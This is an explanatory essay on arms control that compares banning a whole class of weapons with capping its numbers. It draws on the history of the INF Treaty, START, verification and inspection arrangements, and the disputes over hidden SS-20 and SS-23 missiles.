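# Banning a whole class of weapons compared with capping its numbers in arms control

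## Two ways to limit a weapon: a ban and a ceiling

In arms control, rival states restrict their own weapons on condition that the other side does the same. The restriction usually takes one of two forms. A class ban prohibits a defined category of weapon or activity entirely, and people in the field often shorten this to "zero". A ceiling allows the category up to an agreed number or size. The United States and the Soviet Union applied both to their nuclear missiles within a few years, so their treaties offer an unusually direct comparison.

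### The treaties

The earliest agreements were ceilings. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) led in 1972 to an Interim Agreement that temporarily limited launchers for intercontinental missiles on land and in submarines. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in June 1979, set ceilings on all strategic delivery systems (long-range missiles and bombers) and on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The US Senate never approved it. "Strategic" came to mean a range above 5,500 km. US negotiators kept shorter-range weapons out of these talks (Anderson and Nelson, 2019, *The INF Treaty*).

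The Soviet SS-20, which caused the next crisis, fell in that gap. It was a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 km, enough to hit most of Western Europe from deep inside the Soviet Union. In December 1979, NATO decided to negotiate over it and, if the talks failed, to station two new types of American missile in Europe. The Pershing II was a fast ballistic missile with one warhead and, by the US figure, a range of 1,800 km. The ground-launched cruise missile was a naval Tomahawk on a truck, slower than the Pershing II but longer in range and hard to intercept. NATO planned to deploy 108 Pershing IIs and 464 cruise missiles (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012, *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*).

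Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987, after six years of talks. Late in the talks, the two sides replaced a proposed ceiling of 100 warheads each with zero. The treaty banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and they destroyed 2,692 of them. Article I, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, required each party to eliminate its missiles and "not have such systems thereafter".

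Long-range weapons were still limited by ceilings. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START I) allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, lowered the warhead limit to 1,550 and allowed 800 launchers and bombers, including those not in service. None of these treaties is still in force.

### What an inspector has to establish

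Under a ban, a country claims to have no missiles. Under a ceiling of *N*, it claims to have at most *N*. Disproving the first claim requires very different evidence from disproving the second.

Suppose a country has ten garages, each big enough for one missile, and an inspector can open one garage a day. On the first morning she finds a missile. Under a ban, her work is over because the country has broken the treaty. Under a ceiling of six, one missile doesn't show a violation. She has to find seven and know that the seventh isn't one of the first six, moved overnight. Crews can also move missiles into garages she has already opened, so that she counts six when there are eight. A ceiling therefore needs a list of where each missile is, limits on movement or reports of it, and preferably some way to tell one missile from another.

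Neither rule helps the inspector find an eleventh garage that nobody declared. She would have to search the whole country to confirm that *n* = 0, and to confirm that *n* ≤ 6 she would also have to count the missiles she found. A ban makes a violation easier to prove once she has found a missile, but it does not by itself make her more likely to find one.

The INF Treaty used both a ceiling and a ban, because the missiles could not all be eliminated at once. The text, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, set interim ceilings before the ban took full effect. Each side had to reduce its intermediate-range missiles until they carried no more than 200 warheads in total, with no more than 180 on deployed missiles. While those ceilings applied, missiles could be only in declared areas, at declared support facilities or in transit. A transit could last at most 25 days, and the owner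 had to report it within 48 hours of its end. Once the limit reached zero, there were no transits to report because none were lawful.

### Boundaries and units of account

Every ban needs a definition of what it forbids, and the INF Treaty's took a good deal of text. The treaty defined a ballistic missile's range as the greatest distance to which its owner had tested it, and a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before its fuel ran out. If one missile of a type had a range within the prohibited band, the treaty banned every missile of that type. It exempted missiles built solely to intercept objects in the air or in space. It also allowed each side up to 35 fixed launchers for research rockets that might otherwise have looked like banned missiles, which amounts to a small ceiling inside the ban.

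The boundary of the ban still caused problems. Soviet officials maintained that their SS-23 had never flown 500 km in a test, but American negotiators wanted it eliminated anyway. *INF Treaty*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit organisation, explains that the treaty listed the missile by name, separately from the general definition. The first stage of the SS-20 was a harder case, as it was in practice identical to that of the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the Soviet Union could lawfully keep. The SS-25 was thus a permitted look-alike, meaning an allowed item that an observer cannot easily tell from a banned one. According to Bohlen and colleagues, this came to light only in the last weeks of the negotiations and would have prevented an agreement if the two sides had not found a way to monitor the factory.

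A ceiling needs a boundary too, since somebody has to decide which missiles count. It also needs a unit of account, meaning what the parties count. For nuclear missiles, they can count launchers, missiles or warheads, and the choice can decide who comes out ahead. In 1982 the chief US negotiator, Paul Nitze, and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out an informal compromise on a walk in the woods near Geneva. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe, and the United States would give up the Pershing II. An American launcher held four single-warhead cruise missiles, while a Soviet launcher held one SS-20 with three warheads.

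| Unit of account | United States | Soviet Union | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 75 | 75 | 1 to 1 |
| Missiles | 300 | 75 | 4 to 1 |
| Warheads | 300 | 225 | 4 to 3 |

Neither capital took up the proposal, for reasons that went well beyond the numbers. But the same deal was equal, lopsided or somewhere in between, depending on whether a critic counted launchers, missiles or warheads. A ban avoids this problem because two sides with none of these weapons are equal in every unit.

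Early treaties counted launchers and other delivery vehicles largely because states could see them. Fetter and Oelrich, in *Verifying a Prohibition on Nuclear Weapons*, note that satellites could find missiles, submarines and aircraft but could not track individual warheads. Under a launcher count, however, a missile with ten warheads counts the same as a missile with one. START I counted warheads as well, which required more rules. A bomber's load of cruise missiles can change from one day to the next, so negotiators agreed to assign a fixed number to each type of bomber, whatever a particular aircraft carried. For ballistic missiles, the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) describes counting rules that used how much weight a missile could lift and its record in flight tests, along with a ban on encrypting the radio data from those tests.

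Some weapons may have no good unit to measure. In 2026, after the US and Israeli war with Iran, the Middle East Institute looked at how to keep Iran's ballistic missile force small. It found no equivalent of fissile material (the uranium or plutonium in a bomb), which inspectors can measure and track under nuclear agreements.

### How states check, and how much checking is enough

States check on each other partly through national technical means, which are their own satellites, radars and other sensors. The INF Treaty forbade each side to interfere with the other's sensors or hide things from them. States also use on-site inspections, in which the other side's inspectors visit places where limited or banned items are, were or might be. INF inspectors checked the declared stocks, watched the destruction of the missiles and confirmed that bases had shut down. For 13 years, they could also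 make short-notice visits, with 20 allowed a year at first, then 15, then 10. Each side could station inspectors permanently at the exits of one factory, an arrangement called portal monitoring. The Americans watched the plant at Votkinsk, where Soviet workers had assembled the SS-20, and the Soviets watched a former Pershing II plant at Magna, Utah.

All this is partly meant to guard against breakout, a rapid move beyond a treaty's limits using stocks, factories or designs that a state has kept in reserve. Breakout can begin without secret cheating. For example, if a missile can carry more warheads than its owner has loaded on it, and the spare warheads are in storage, the owner can quickly exceed a warhead ceiling by loading them. Bohlen and colleagues mention Russian worries about this kind of reserve in the American force.

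No inspection system catches everything, so officials needed a standard for what was good enough. Under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter, the standard was "adequate" verification, which meant that the United States would detect any cheating that posed a significant military risk in time to respond. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a 1985 study by the Stockholm peace research institute, quotes Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, on the "double bind" this was supposed to create for a cheater: violations small enough to hide would not be worth the political risk, and violations large enough to matter would be detected. The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" with "effective" and implied that it was asking for more. Yet when Nitze defended the INF Treaty before the Senate in 1988, his test was much the same. Fetter and Oelrich quote him as wanting to detect any militarily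 significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". James Baker, the secretary of state, gave the Senate nearly the same formula for START I in 1992. US officials therefore judged a ban (the INF Treaty) and a ceiling (START I) by much the same standard, which makes it fairer to compare them.

A militarily significant violation is cheating large enough to change the military balance before the other side can respond. How large that is has never been settled. SIPRI discusses a proposal to end the production of fissile material, under which monitoring would have counted as adequate even if it missed a yearly diversion equal to one per cent of the US stockpile, which was enough for at least 1,000 bombs. Brown remarked that a president who called this adequate would probably end up on the front page of the *New York Times*. For a future ban on all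 nuclear weapons, Fetter and Oelrich put the threshold at several dozen to a hundred usable weapons.

Some critics rejected the standard altogether. One group argued that every breach matters, because a state that gets away with small violations will try larger ones. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* objected that detecting a violation is not the same as responding to it, and pointed to the long argument in Washington over what to do about Soviet violations the United States had already found. This objection has force against both bans and ceilings. No treaty can meet a demand for proof that nothing is hidden, but a ban invites that demand more than a ceiling does, because "none" sounds like a promise of certainty. Nitze refused to make that promise, testifying that no verification regime could rule out a few missiles "hidden away somewhere" in the Soviet Union (reported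 in Belcher 1988, *INF treaty safeguards unprecedented*).

### What supporters and critics claim for a ban

The best-known argument for a ban is that it is easier to verify. Christopher Blair and Joshua Schwartz argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) that checking is substantially easier when the mere existence of a weapon is a violation. Paul Nitze had implied as much a week after the signing of the INF Treaty, in a speech filed with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988). He said START would need inspections of suspect sites and wider monitoring of factories because it would limit missiles "rather than banning them". His remark is good evidence of what negotiators thought a ceiling required, but it doesn't establish whether a ban would catch more cheating.

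Supporters also expect a ban to set a clearer norm, because a rule of "none" is much easier for most people to understand than a counting rule for bombers. They expect a ban to destroy more weapons too, since a ceiling set at or above what the parties already own requires no destruction. But a low ceiling on a large force can remove more weapons than a ban on a small class.

These gains come with two risks. One is displacement, in which a military role shifts from banned or capped weapons to weapons the treaty doesn't limit. The INF ban covered both nuclear and conventional missiles on land, but the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* points out that it did not apply to missiles launched from ships or aircraft. The other risk is that a ban breaks down more easily than a ceiling. Blair and Schwartz thought the INF Treaty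 might have had a better chance of surviving if it had let Russia and the United States keep a limited number of missiles while China and others built theirs.

Anderson and Nelson also call the treaty inflexible, but much of their evidence concerns features that a ban need not have. The INF Treaty had no expiry date, no regular review conference and no procedure for updating its terms, and its inspections ended in 2001 although the ban continued. START I and New START set ceilings and had end dates, so comparing only these treaties cannot show whether the INF Treaty was inflexible because it was a ban or because it was permanent.

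## The INF Treaty as a ceiling of 100 warheads and as a ban

The INF negotiations allow a closer comparison of a ban with a ceiling than the INF Treaty and START do. In March 1987 the United States gave the Soviet Union a draft that let each side keep 100 warheads on its longer-range INF missiles, and in September it presented another that let them keep none. The parties and the main weapons were the same, so comparing the drafts is about as close as arms control comes to a controlled experiment, although a few other things changed over those six months.

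Most of the detail comes from the US government. Staples (1988), in *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"*, circulated a long staff paper that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had prepared for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The administration was then trying to get the treaty through the Senate, so it had a strong incentive to present the treaty's inspection rules as sufficient.

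### The Reykjavik ceiling

In November 1981 Reagan had proposed eliminating only the longer-range missiles, such as the SS-20 and the Pershing II. When Moscow refused, Washington offered ceilings. In 1983 its negotiators suggested equal ceilings of between 50 and 450 warheads, and that November they proposed 420. The Soviet side rejected them all because it would not accept any of the new American missiles in Europe.

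When they met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in principle that each side could have 100 warheads on longer-range missiles, with none in Europe. The Soviet warheads would be in Soviet Asia and the American ones on US territory. Each SS-20 carried three warheads, so the Soviet Union could keep 33 of them. In January 1985 it had at least 396 SS-20 launchers at operational bases, twelve times as many. Gorbachev made the deal conditional on limits to Reagan's missile defence programme, but dropped that condition on 28 February 1987.

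The negotiators argued even over this small remainder. Moscow wanted to keep American missiles out of Alaska, from which they could have reached Soviet territory. Washington wanted to move some missiles home from Europe without destroying them, so that it could reach equality with the Soviet Union early in the reductions. Soviet negotiators objected that this would be a build-up on American soil.

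An equal ceiling was even more awkward for the shorter-range missiles (500 to 1,000 km). American officials put the Soviet force at about 135, and the United States had none deployed. A freeze at existing levels would have preserved a Soviet monopoly. An equal ceiling at the Soviet level would have let the United States build up to it, and Washington insisted on that right. The National Security Archive (2019), which published records from both governments, describes Gorbachev objecting to this when he met Shultz in Moscow in April 1987, because the United States would be matching weapons that the Soviet Union was willing to destroy. NATO governments spent the next two months deciding whether to deploy such missiles themselves or press for their elimination.

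### Inspecting a force of 100 warheads

The United States presented its draft treaty on 4 March 1987 and added the inspection rules on 12 March. Each side would name the places where it made, stored, repaired and deployed the missiles. A missile or part found anywhere else would be a violation. They would also exchange missile numbers, locations and technical data, and update them as their forces changed. Washington needed even basic data because no American official had ever seen an SS-20, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*.

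Inspectors would also live at the other side's facilities. Administration officials privately expected about 200 inspectors on each side, spread over six to 14 sites where the missiles were produced, assembled, stored, maintained or deployed. At a factory still allowed to make missiles, they would have counted the missiles that came out.

None of this would have helped with undeclared sites. The draft therefore provided for short-notice inspections of suspect sites, with no right of refusal. An official told the Los Angeles Times that the Soviets could in principle ask to see CIA headquarters, and the Americans would then ask to see the KGB's. He expected this prospect to restrain both sides.

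The draft also had to allow flight tests. A country that relies on 33 missiles needs to fire one now and then to know that the others work, and it may need to replace the ones it fires. According to the agency's paper, the two sides could not ban production or testing as long as they expected to keep some missiles. To make the tests informative, the American draft would have required each side to broadcast the engineering data from its flights without encryption. The Soviets were encrypting more than 90 per cent of theirs, by the American estimate.

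A working force also needs spares, and a limit on deployed warheads does not cover missiles in storage. This problem came up in August 1983, when the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov offered to "liquidate" surplus missiles in Europe. American negotiators concluded that he meant one missile for each surplus launcher and that Soviet factories could keep making and stockpiling more. Richter, in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, reports that in November 1987 the United States declared 120 deployed Pershing IIs, although NATO had planned for 108, and another 127 that were not deployed. The figure worried some members of the West German government. The Soviet draft of April 1987 would have limited non-deployed missiles and launchers, but inspectors would then have had to count those as well as the deployed ones.

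Finally, the American draft let a state convert some of the missiles it was giving up, reusing their parts in types that the treaty did not limit in the same way. The United States wanted to be able to turn Pershing IIs into a shorter-range version, the Pershing IB. The Soviet Union objected to this and to the possible transfer of ground-launched cruise missiles to ships. Each conversion would have created another permitted look-alike, and inspectors would have had to confirm that it had not been converted back.

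Several senior Americans doubted that the INF limits could be verified. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, wrote in a memo that high standards of verification were unlikely under the INF and START proposals. The memo is in the Reagan Library's *INF (Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces) Agreement Materials (3)*, attached to a White House paper of 8 July 1987. The same paper mentions testimony by Kenneth Adelman, the head of the arms control agency, that the United States had only 30 to 40 per cent confidence in verification. Jack Kemp, a Republican congressman then running for president, called the remaining force a "100 warhead loophole". He thought verification would be hopeless if the Soviets could keep mobile SS-20s in Asia and move them at will.

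### From 100 warheads to none

American officials had been telling the Soviets for months that banning the missiles entirely would make inspection easier. When Shultz met the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, in Moscow in April 1987, experts from both sides discussed verification separately. The Americans said that the hardest verification problems would become simpler if the Soviets gave up their last 100 warheads. They argued again in Geneva that spring that a ban would be easier to monitor than a treaty that allowed some missiles to remain.

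On 12 June, NATO foreign ministers called for eliminating both longer-range and shorter-range missiles worldwide, a proposal that became known as double global zero. Five days later a Soviet general, Nikolai Chervov, had lunch in Geneva with the chief American INF negotiator, Maynard Glitman. Chervov offered to take the idea back to Moscow if the United States would destroy its missiles rather than convert them. Glitman got permission to answer, unofficially, that Washington would consider it. Gorbachev told the Politburo on 9 July that he was adopting double global zero and announced it in an interview with an Indonesian newspaper on 22 July.

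The United States gave up conversion within a week. On 14 September it presented a revised draft that also banned production, modernisation and flight tests. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1987), Reagan described the draft as a "logical progression" from a text that reduced the missiles to a specified level.

The ban on flight tests depended on how quickly the missiles would be eliminated, as well as on eliminating all of them. The Soviets still wanted five years to eliminate the longer-range missiles, and the United States wanted three. The United States believed that over five years both sides would have to continue testing to keep their remaining missiles reliable. The Soviets accepted three years in October, which made a complete ban on production and testing possible. A ban that takes effect slowly can therefore need many of the same rules as a ceiling while the missiles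 are still in service.

The change from a ceiling to a ban also affected how the missiles were destroyed. Soviet officials wanted to dispose of some by launching them. The Americans objected at first because data from the flights could help keep a secret force reliable, but they eventually accepted up to 100 such launches in the treaty's first six months. The treaty barred the country launching a missile from collecting flight data, apart from an unencrypted signal for safety. Washington had wanted test data broadcast openly under the ceiling so that it could study the missiles, but under the ban it wanted as little data as possible to exist.

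| | Ceiling draft, March 1987 | Signed treaty, December 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Longer-range missiles | 100 warheads a side, none in Europe | None after three years |
| Shorter-range missiles | Equal limit at the Soviet level | None after 18 months |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Flight tests | Allowed, with open broadcast of data | Banned |
| Conversion | Allowed within limits | Banned |
| Inspection of undeclared suspect sites | On demand | None |
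| Permanent inspectors | About 200 a side at six to 14 sites, by officials' estimate | 30 a side at one factory |

Shortly before the signing, Shultz said that verifying the INF Treaty was simple compared with verifying limits on strategic missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Verification*. The treaty would outlaw making, storing and deploying the missiles it covered, and he thought a total ban was easier to police than a numerical limit. John Rhinelander, a former legal adviser in the SALT talks, warned that if negotiators tried to make sure neither side exceeded START's planned limit of 6,000 warheads by even one, the procedures would become almost impossibly cumbersome.

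Rhinelander's remedy was to accept that small violations would go unnoticed and would not matter militarily. A ceiling is most burdensome when governments insist on an exact count. Comparing the two INF drafts makes ceilings look worse because Washington wanted very high confidence about a very small force.

### What the inspectors did

The final treaty relied on declared sites. The Soviet Union listed 133 in three countries and the United States 34 in six. For two months in the summer of 1988, inspectors checked the declared numbers at these sites, except the missile factories. They then began short-notice visits to check the number of missiles at sites still in use and to make sure none had returned to the closed ones.

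According to Richter, the visiting side had to give at least 16 hours' notice before landing for a short-notice visit, but it did not have to say where it was going. It named the site between four and 24 hours after arrival. Within an hour of the naming, the host had to stop moving missiles, launchers and support equipment out of the site, and within nine hours the inspectors had to be there. Up to ten inspectors could then spend 24 hours looking through any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned item. The host could open some covered objects itself and let the inspectors look in from the entrance.

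The Soviets first assumed that inspectors would count the missiles their hosts showed them. The Americans wanted inspectors to look for missiles their hosts hadn't shown them, and the Soviets later agreed. During the reductions, inspectors still had to compare what they found with a declared figure, which was zero once a base had closed.

Inspectors had no right to visit a site that was not on the list of declared sites. If a government kept missiles in an undeclared warehouse, the other side would have to find them with satellites or spies and then complain.

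### The SS-25 and the return of factory monitoring

After double global zero, American officials thought they could also do without permanent inspectors at factories, because there would be no lawful missile production to count. In October 1987, shortly before Shultz went to Moscow, the Soviets disclosed that the first stages of the SS-20 and the SS-25 were "outwardly similar, though not interchangeable".

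This created two ways to cheat. The Soviets could make first stages under cover of the lawful SS-25 programme and use them to build SS-20s elsewhere. Or they could hide a complete SS-20 inside the launch canister of the slightly larger SS-25, which The Moscow Times (2012) gives as the inspectors' main concern. Both missiles travelled on trucks, and the Votkinsk plant had assembled both. Satellite images could show a truck leaving the plant with a canister, but not which missile was inside.

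The Soviets proposed portal monitoring at Votkinsk as the remedy and got the same right at Magna in return. Each side could station 30 inspectors at the other's plant. The inspectors could image the inside of every missile canister that left the plant, without damaging it. They could also have eight canisters a year opened at one end to measure the stages.

The Americans also wanted a check at the SS-25 bases, where the missiles stood in garages with retractable roofs. Up to six times a year, at short notice, the United States could ask the Soviets to open the roofs and bring the missiles out on their launchers. The Soviets had to leave the missiles in view long enough for American satellites to look for SS-20s among them.

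These measures did not satisfy everyone. In November 1987 Richard Perle, who had recently left the Pentagon, told the White House that he might not be able to support the treaty. According to a memo in the Reagan Library file, he cited the SS-25 problem as an example of the mistakes haste could cause. During the ratification debate, Senator Sam Nunn argued that a badly worded clause would allow the Soviets to make a key element of the SS-20. Officials rebutted the claim at length, but the negotiators still had to return to Geneva for a marathon session, according to the Foreign Service Journal (2012).

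The SS-25 looked like the SS-20, and a ceiling would not have avoided this problem, because the Soviets would have had both SS-25s and lawful SS-20s. Inspectors at Votkinsk would have had to identify each SS-20 and then account for it somewhere in Asia. Under the ban, they only had to establish that a canister did not contain an SS-20. The ban made their task easier, but inspectors were still needed because the factory went on making SS-25s.

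Weinberger wanted to keep some INF missiles with conventional warheads, but Reagan overruled him, according to the National Security Archive. If Weinberger had got his way, inspectors would have had to distinguish lawful conventional missiles from banned nuclear ones of the same design.

### How much of the change came from zero

The case for zero is strongest on production and flight tests, where the official account depends little on trusting the officials. A state has reasons to test and replace its missiles until it gives them all up. A ceiling could perhaps include a ban on production for a few years, but the state would have to accept an ageing force that it couldn't test.

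By contrast, a ceiling could have included the treaty's rule against converting missiles if Washington had agreed. The Soviet draft of April 1987 accepted a ceiling of 100 warheads and already barred both sides from converting their missiles. In June, Chervov made an end to conversion a condition for zero. The rule entered the treaty together with zero because Moscow asked for it.

The hardest change to explain is the loss of suspect-site inspections. The administration said it no longer needed them because the Soviets had agreed to scrap all the missiles, which would leave no working factories or launch sites to inspect. Yet a ban does not make an undeclared missile any easier to find. Nitze answered that a few hidden missiles would not matter militarily, because the Soviets could not test a secret force, train crews for it or maintain its bases without giving themselves away.

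American negotiators also had a less flattering reason for easing their inspection demands in late August. Time reported that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies had resisted the original proposal because they feared the Soviets might accept it. A Pentagon official said that the thought of Soviet inspectors in a Martin Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall". Some hard-liners had seen the original demands as a way to make Moscow reject the treaty.

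The sources disagree about how far Moscow had gone in accepting inspections. The National Security Archive concludes that the Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting the March proposal for inspections at any time and place, and were prepared to go further. According to Staples, the Soviet draft of April left out suspect-site inspections, and the two sides still differed radically over them in June. By then, however, Moscow was asking for access to American military bases in third countries worldwide. On either account, Washington had good reason to think about what Soviet inspectors might see.

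The administration made little effort to hide this. According to the agency's paper, after July the United States weighed the benefits of suspect-site inspections against Soviet access to sensitive facilities and private property, and decided against such inspections. Nitze told the National Press Club in December that giving Soviet inspectors the right to go anywhere at any time was not in America's interest, according to the text in the CIA file. In his message sending the treaty to the Senate, reproduced in FAS's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*, Reagan described the short-notice inspections as a way to check Soviet compliance while protecting sensitive defence and intelligence sites.

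These worries also predated double global zero. In 1983 the Defense Nuclear Agency, part of the Pentagon, had commissioned a study of how inspectors might check a numerical limit on shorter-range Soviet missiles. In *An Assessment of the Utility of On-Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification*, Baker, Hart and Doherty concluded that inspections would have to be fairly intrusive to be most useful, and warned that such inspections might be unacceptable to the United States and its allies as well as to the Soviet Union. Washington might well have retreated from its demand for intrusive inspections under a ceiling too, once the Soviets began to take it seriously.

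Some who wanted zero still thought suspect-site inspections were necessary. Kemp would support a treaty only if it included both a true global zero and inspections of suspect sites on demand. After the retreat, James Hackett of the Heritage Foundation complained that the new arrangements did not guarantee that the Soviets wouldn't cheat.

Still, the official explanation was more than an excuse invented in August. In April, while Washington was still demanding inspections anywhere, American experts had told the Soviets that zero would simplify verification. This does not settle the matter, since the United States had preferred zero from the beginning and would naturally use any argument for it.

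Nitze thought START needed suspect-site inspections because it would limit missiles rather than ban them, and in the same December speech he welcomed Soviet agreement to such inspections in principle. If fear of Soviet inspectors had been the only reason for dropping these inspections from the INF Treaty, he should have opposed them in START as well. His distinction between a ban and a limit therefore had some effect on what Washington was willing to accept.

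That may not have been the only difference, though. START dealt with the central part of both arsenals, and Time considered the INF missiles little more than a sideshow. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a January 1988 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, went further and argued that the Soviets had essentially no motive to cheat on the INF Treaty because they could lawfully build more long-range missiles. Washington may have accepted fewer inspections for INF partly because it had less to lose. The 1987 drafts are not enough to distinguish that explanation from Nitze's, because the United States never had to decide whether to open its undeclared sites to Soviet inspectors to get a ceiling of 100 warheads.

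## What a hidden missile is worth under a ban and under a ceiling

When the Senate took up the INF Treaty in January 1988, much of the argument was about whether the Soviet Union had more SS-20 missiles than the roughly 650 it had declared and promised to destroy. If it did, it could destroy every missile on its list and still keep a secret force at sites that American inspectors had no right to visit.

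### The argument over 650 missiles

American intelligence agencies disagreed on how many SS-20s there were. The figures below come from press clippings in the CIA file, and nearly all trace back to the New York City Tribune, a conservative newspaper that relied on unnamed officials.

| Who gave the figure | SS-20 missiles |
|---|---|
| CIA and State Department, 1987 | 550 to 600 |
| Soviet declaration, December 1987 | 650 |
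| CIA and State Department, after the declaration | 700 |
| Draft national estimate by all the agencies, early 1988 | 950 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 1,000 to 1,200 |
| Highest figure among the agency's analysts | 2,250 |

Most of the gap came from missiles in storage. A launcher can fire again if its crew has a reload, and the Pentagon had long assumed that each launcher had at least one. At the time of the signing, the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit* listed 441 SS-20s in service. One reload for each brings the total to 882, and missiles kept for test flights and repairs would take it past 1,000. The Soviet declaration left only about 200 missiles for reloads, test flights and repairs combined.

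The CIA and the State Department, by contrast, had estimated too low, and they raised their estimate when the Soviets declared more missiles than expected. This is slight evidence that Moscow was not hiding missiles. A government planning to hide some would have had little reason to declare more than the CIA thought it had, although Moscow may not have known what the CIA thought.

According to the Tribune, Frank Carlucci, Weinberger's successor as defence secretary, pressed Leonard Perroots, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, to lower his figure. Perroots refused because no new intelligence cast doubt on it. The story is plausible because the administration badly wanted the treaty ratified, but the paper's sources presumably had their own reasons for telling it.

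Jesse Helms, the senior Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, used the agency's estimate to accuse the Soviets of concealing between 165 and 300 SS-20s. Officials replied that the CIA's lower estimate was consistent with the Soviet declaration. In March, Helms said officials were telling senators one thing in public and another in closed session. The Los Angeles Times' *Shultz Defends U.S. Testimony on Missile Pact* reports that Shultz responded angrily to the charge and that several committee members who had heard the secret testimony took his side.

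The dispute seems to have faded without a formal settlement. The Senate approved the treaty in May 1988 by 93 votes to 5. Harahan (2019), in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, dates the Soviet Union's destruction of the last of 654 SS-20s to May 1991. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, reports that 509 SS-20 launchers were destroyed. That is about 1.3 missiles per launcher, well below the two or more that the Pentagon had assumed, but the figure covers only what the Soviets declared.

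Better evidence comes from a report on Soviet treaty violations that the executive branch sent to Congress in March 1993. The INF violations that Hafemeister reproduces from it are minor. For example, the Soviets moved missiles on their launchers when they should have moved them separately, and for ten days they refused to let Americans X-ray missiles leaving Votkinsk. His list does not include a secret SS-20 force. By 1993 the Soviet Union had broken up, and many people who would have known about 300 hidden missiles were freer to talk. The omission is weaker evidence against a hidden force of ten.

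### The arithmetic of a sighting

Suppose a treaty sets a ceiling of 500 missiles for each side, and each side's count of the other's missiles can be wrong by 10 per cent in either direction. A lawful force of 500 could then produce any count from 450 to 550, and an unlawful force of 550 could produce any count from 495 to 605. If analysts count 530, they can't tell whether the country has cheated. It would need at least 612 missiles before even the lowest possible count exceeded 550, the highest count a lawful force could produce.

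An error of 10 per cent is optimistic compared with the SS-20 dispute, in which the highest agency estimate was about twice the lowest. That dispute was not unusual. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States to Monitor* the SALT II treaty acknowledged that American monitoring had sometimes underestimated and sometimes overestimated the pace of Soviet deployments.

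Now suppose the treaty allows no missiles and the country hides 50. Each has a 5 per cent chance of being seen in any one year, independently of the others. If *p* is the yearly chance for one missile and *n* is the number of missiles, the chance of at least one sighting is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 50 missiles this comes to 92 per cent, and with ten it is 40 per cent. Under a ban, one sighting is enough.

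The result depends heavily on the assumption that each missile is detected independently, so the chance of detection depends on the number of separate hiding places. If all 50 missiles sit in one depot, the other side finds either the depot or nothing, and the yearly chance of detection falls back towards 5 per cent.

| Separate hiding places | Chance of a sighting in one year | Chance within five years |
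|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 23% |
| 5 | 23% | 72% |
| 10 | 40% | 92% |
| 50 | 92% | Over 99.9% |

Even the last column overstates the chance of detection, because it treats each year's chance as independent of the others. If satellites have missed a depot once, they will probably miss it again.

This also makes some of the figures in the 1988 debate hard to interpret. The Tribune cited intelligence assessments that gave the United States only about a 20 per cent chance of detecting an illegally deployed SS-20. It added that a reconnaissance satellite needed for the search was grounded after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. If the 20 per cent applied to each missile separately, ten missiles in ten places would give an 89 per cent chance of at least one sighting. If it applied to a whole hidden force, the chance would still be about 20 per cent. The newspaper did not explain which was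 meant, or over what period.

A ceiling can also make one sighting decisive if it restricts where missiles may be kept. The American draft of March 1987 allowed 100 warheads but made any missile outside a declared site a violation, so the same calculation would have applied to missiles hidden elsewhere. The ban still had the advantage of leaving no lawful SS-20s among which to hide illegal ones. Under the ceiling, the Soviets could have kept extra missiles at a declared base or explained one on the road as a lawful transfer.

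Inspectors can reduce even that problem if they can tell one lawful weapon from another, for instance by putting a unique tag on each. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Fetter (1998) calculates how few weapons they would then need to examine. If 10 per cent of the warheads in a stockpile are illegal, a random sample of 28 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If only 1 per cent are illegal, the chance drops to about 25 per cent. Sampling therefore works well against large-scale cheating inside the declared stockpile, but it can't detect a warhead in an undeclared warehouse.

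### The SS-23s in Eastern Europe

A case in early 1990 tested what the sighting of a banned missile proves. In October 1989 the Soviet Union announced that it had destroyed all its SS-23s, the shorter-range missile that American negotiators had insisted on banning by name. In March 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying some SS-23s of its own. When the United States asked about them, it learned that Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had them too.

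The Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) puts the number of undeclared SS-23s in Eastern Europe at 72, or 24 for each country. The Soviets had declared 239, so the undeclared missiles added 30 per cent to the known total. Henry Hyde, then the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee, complained in *The SS-23 Issue* (1990) that the United States had had no idea they existed. A 1988 Pentagon publication had put the Soviet total at "over 75" SS-23s. After the discovery, reports first put the number in Eastern Europe at about 100, then at fewer than 50, before Washington settled on 72.

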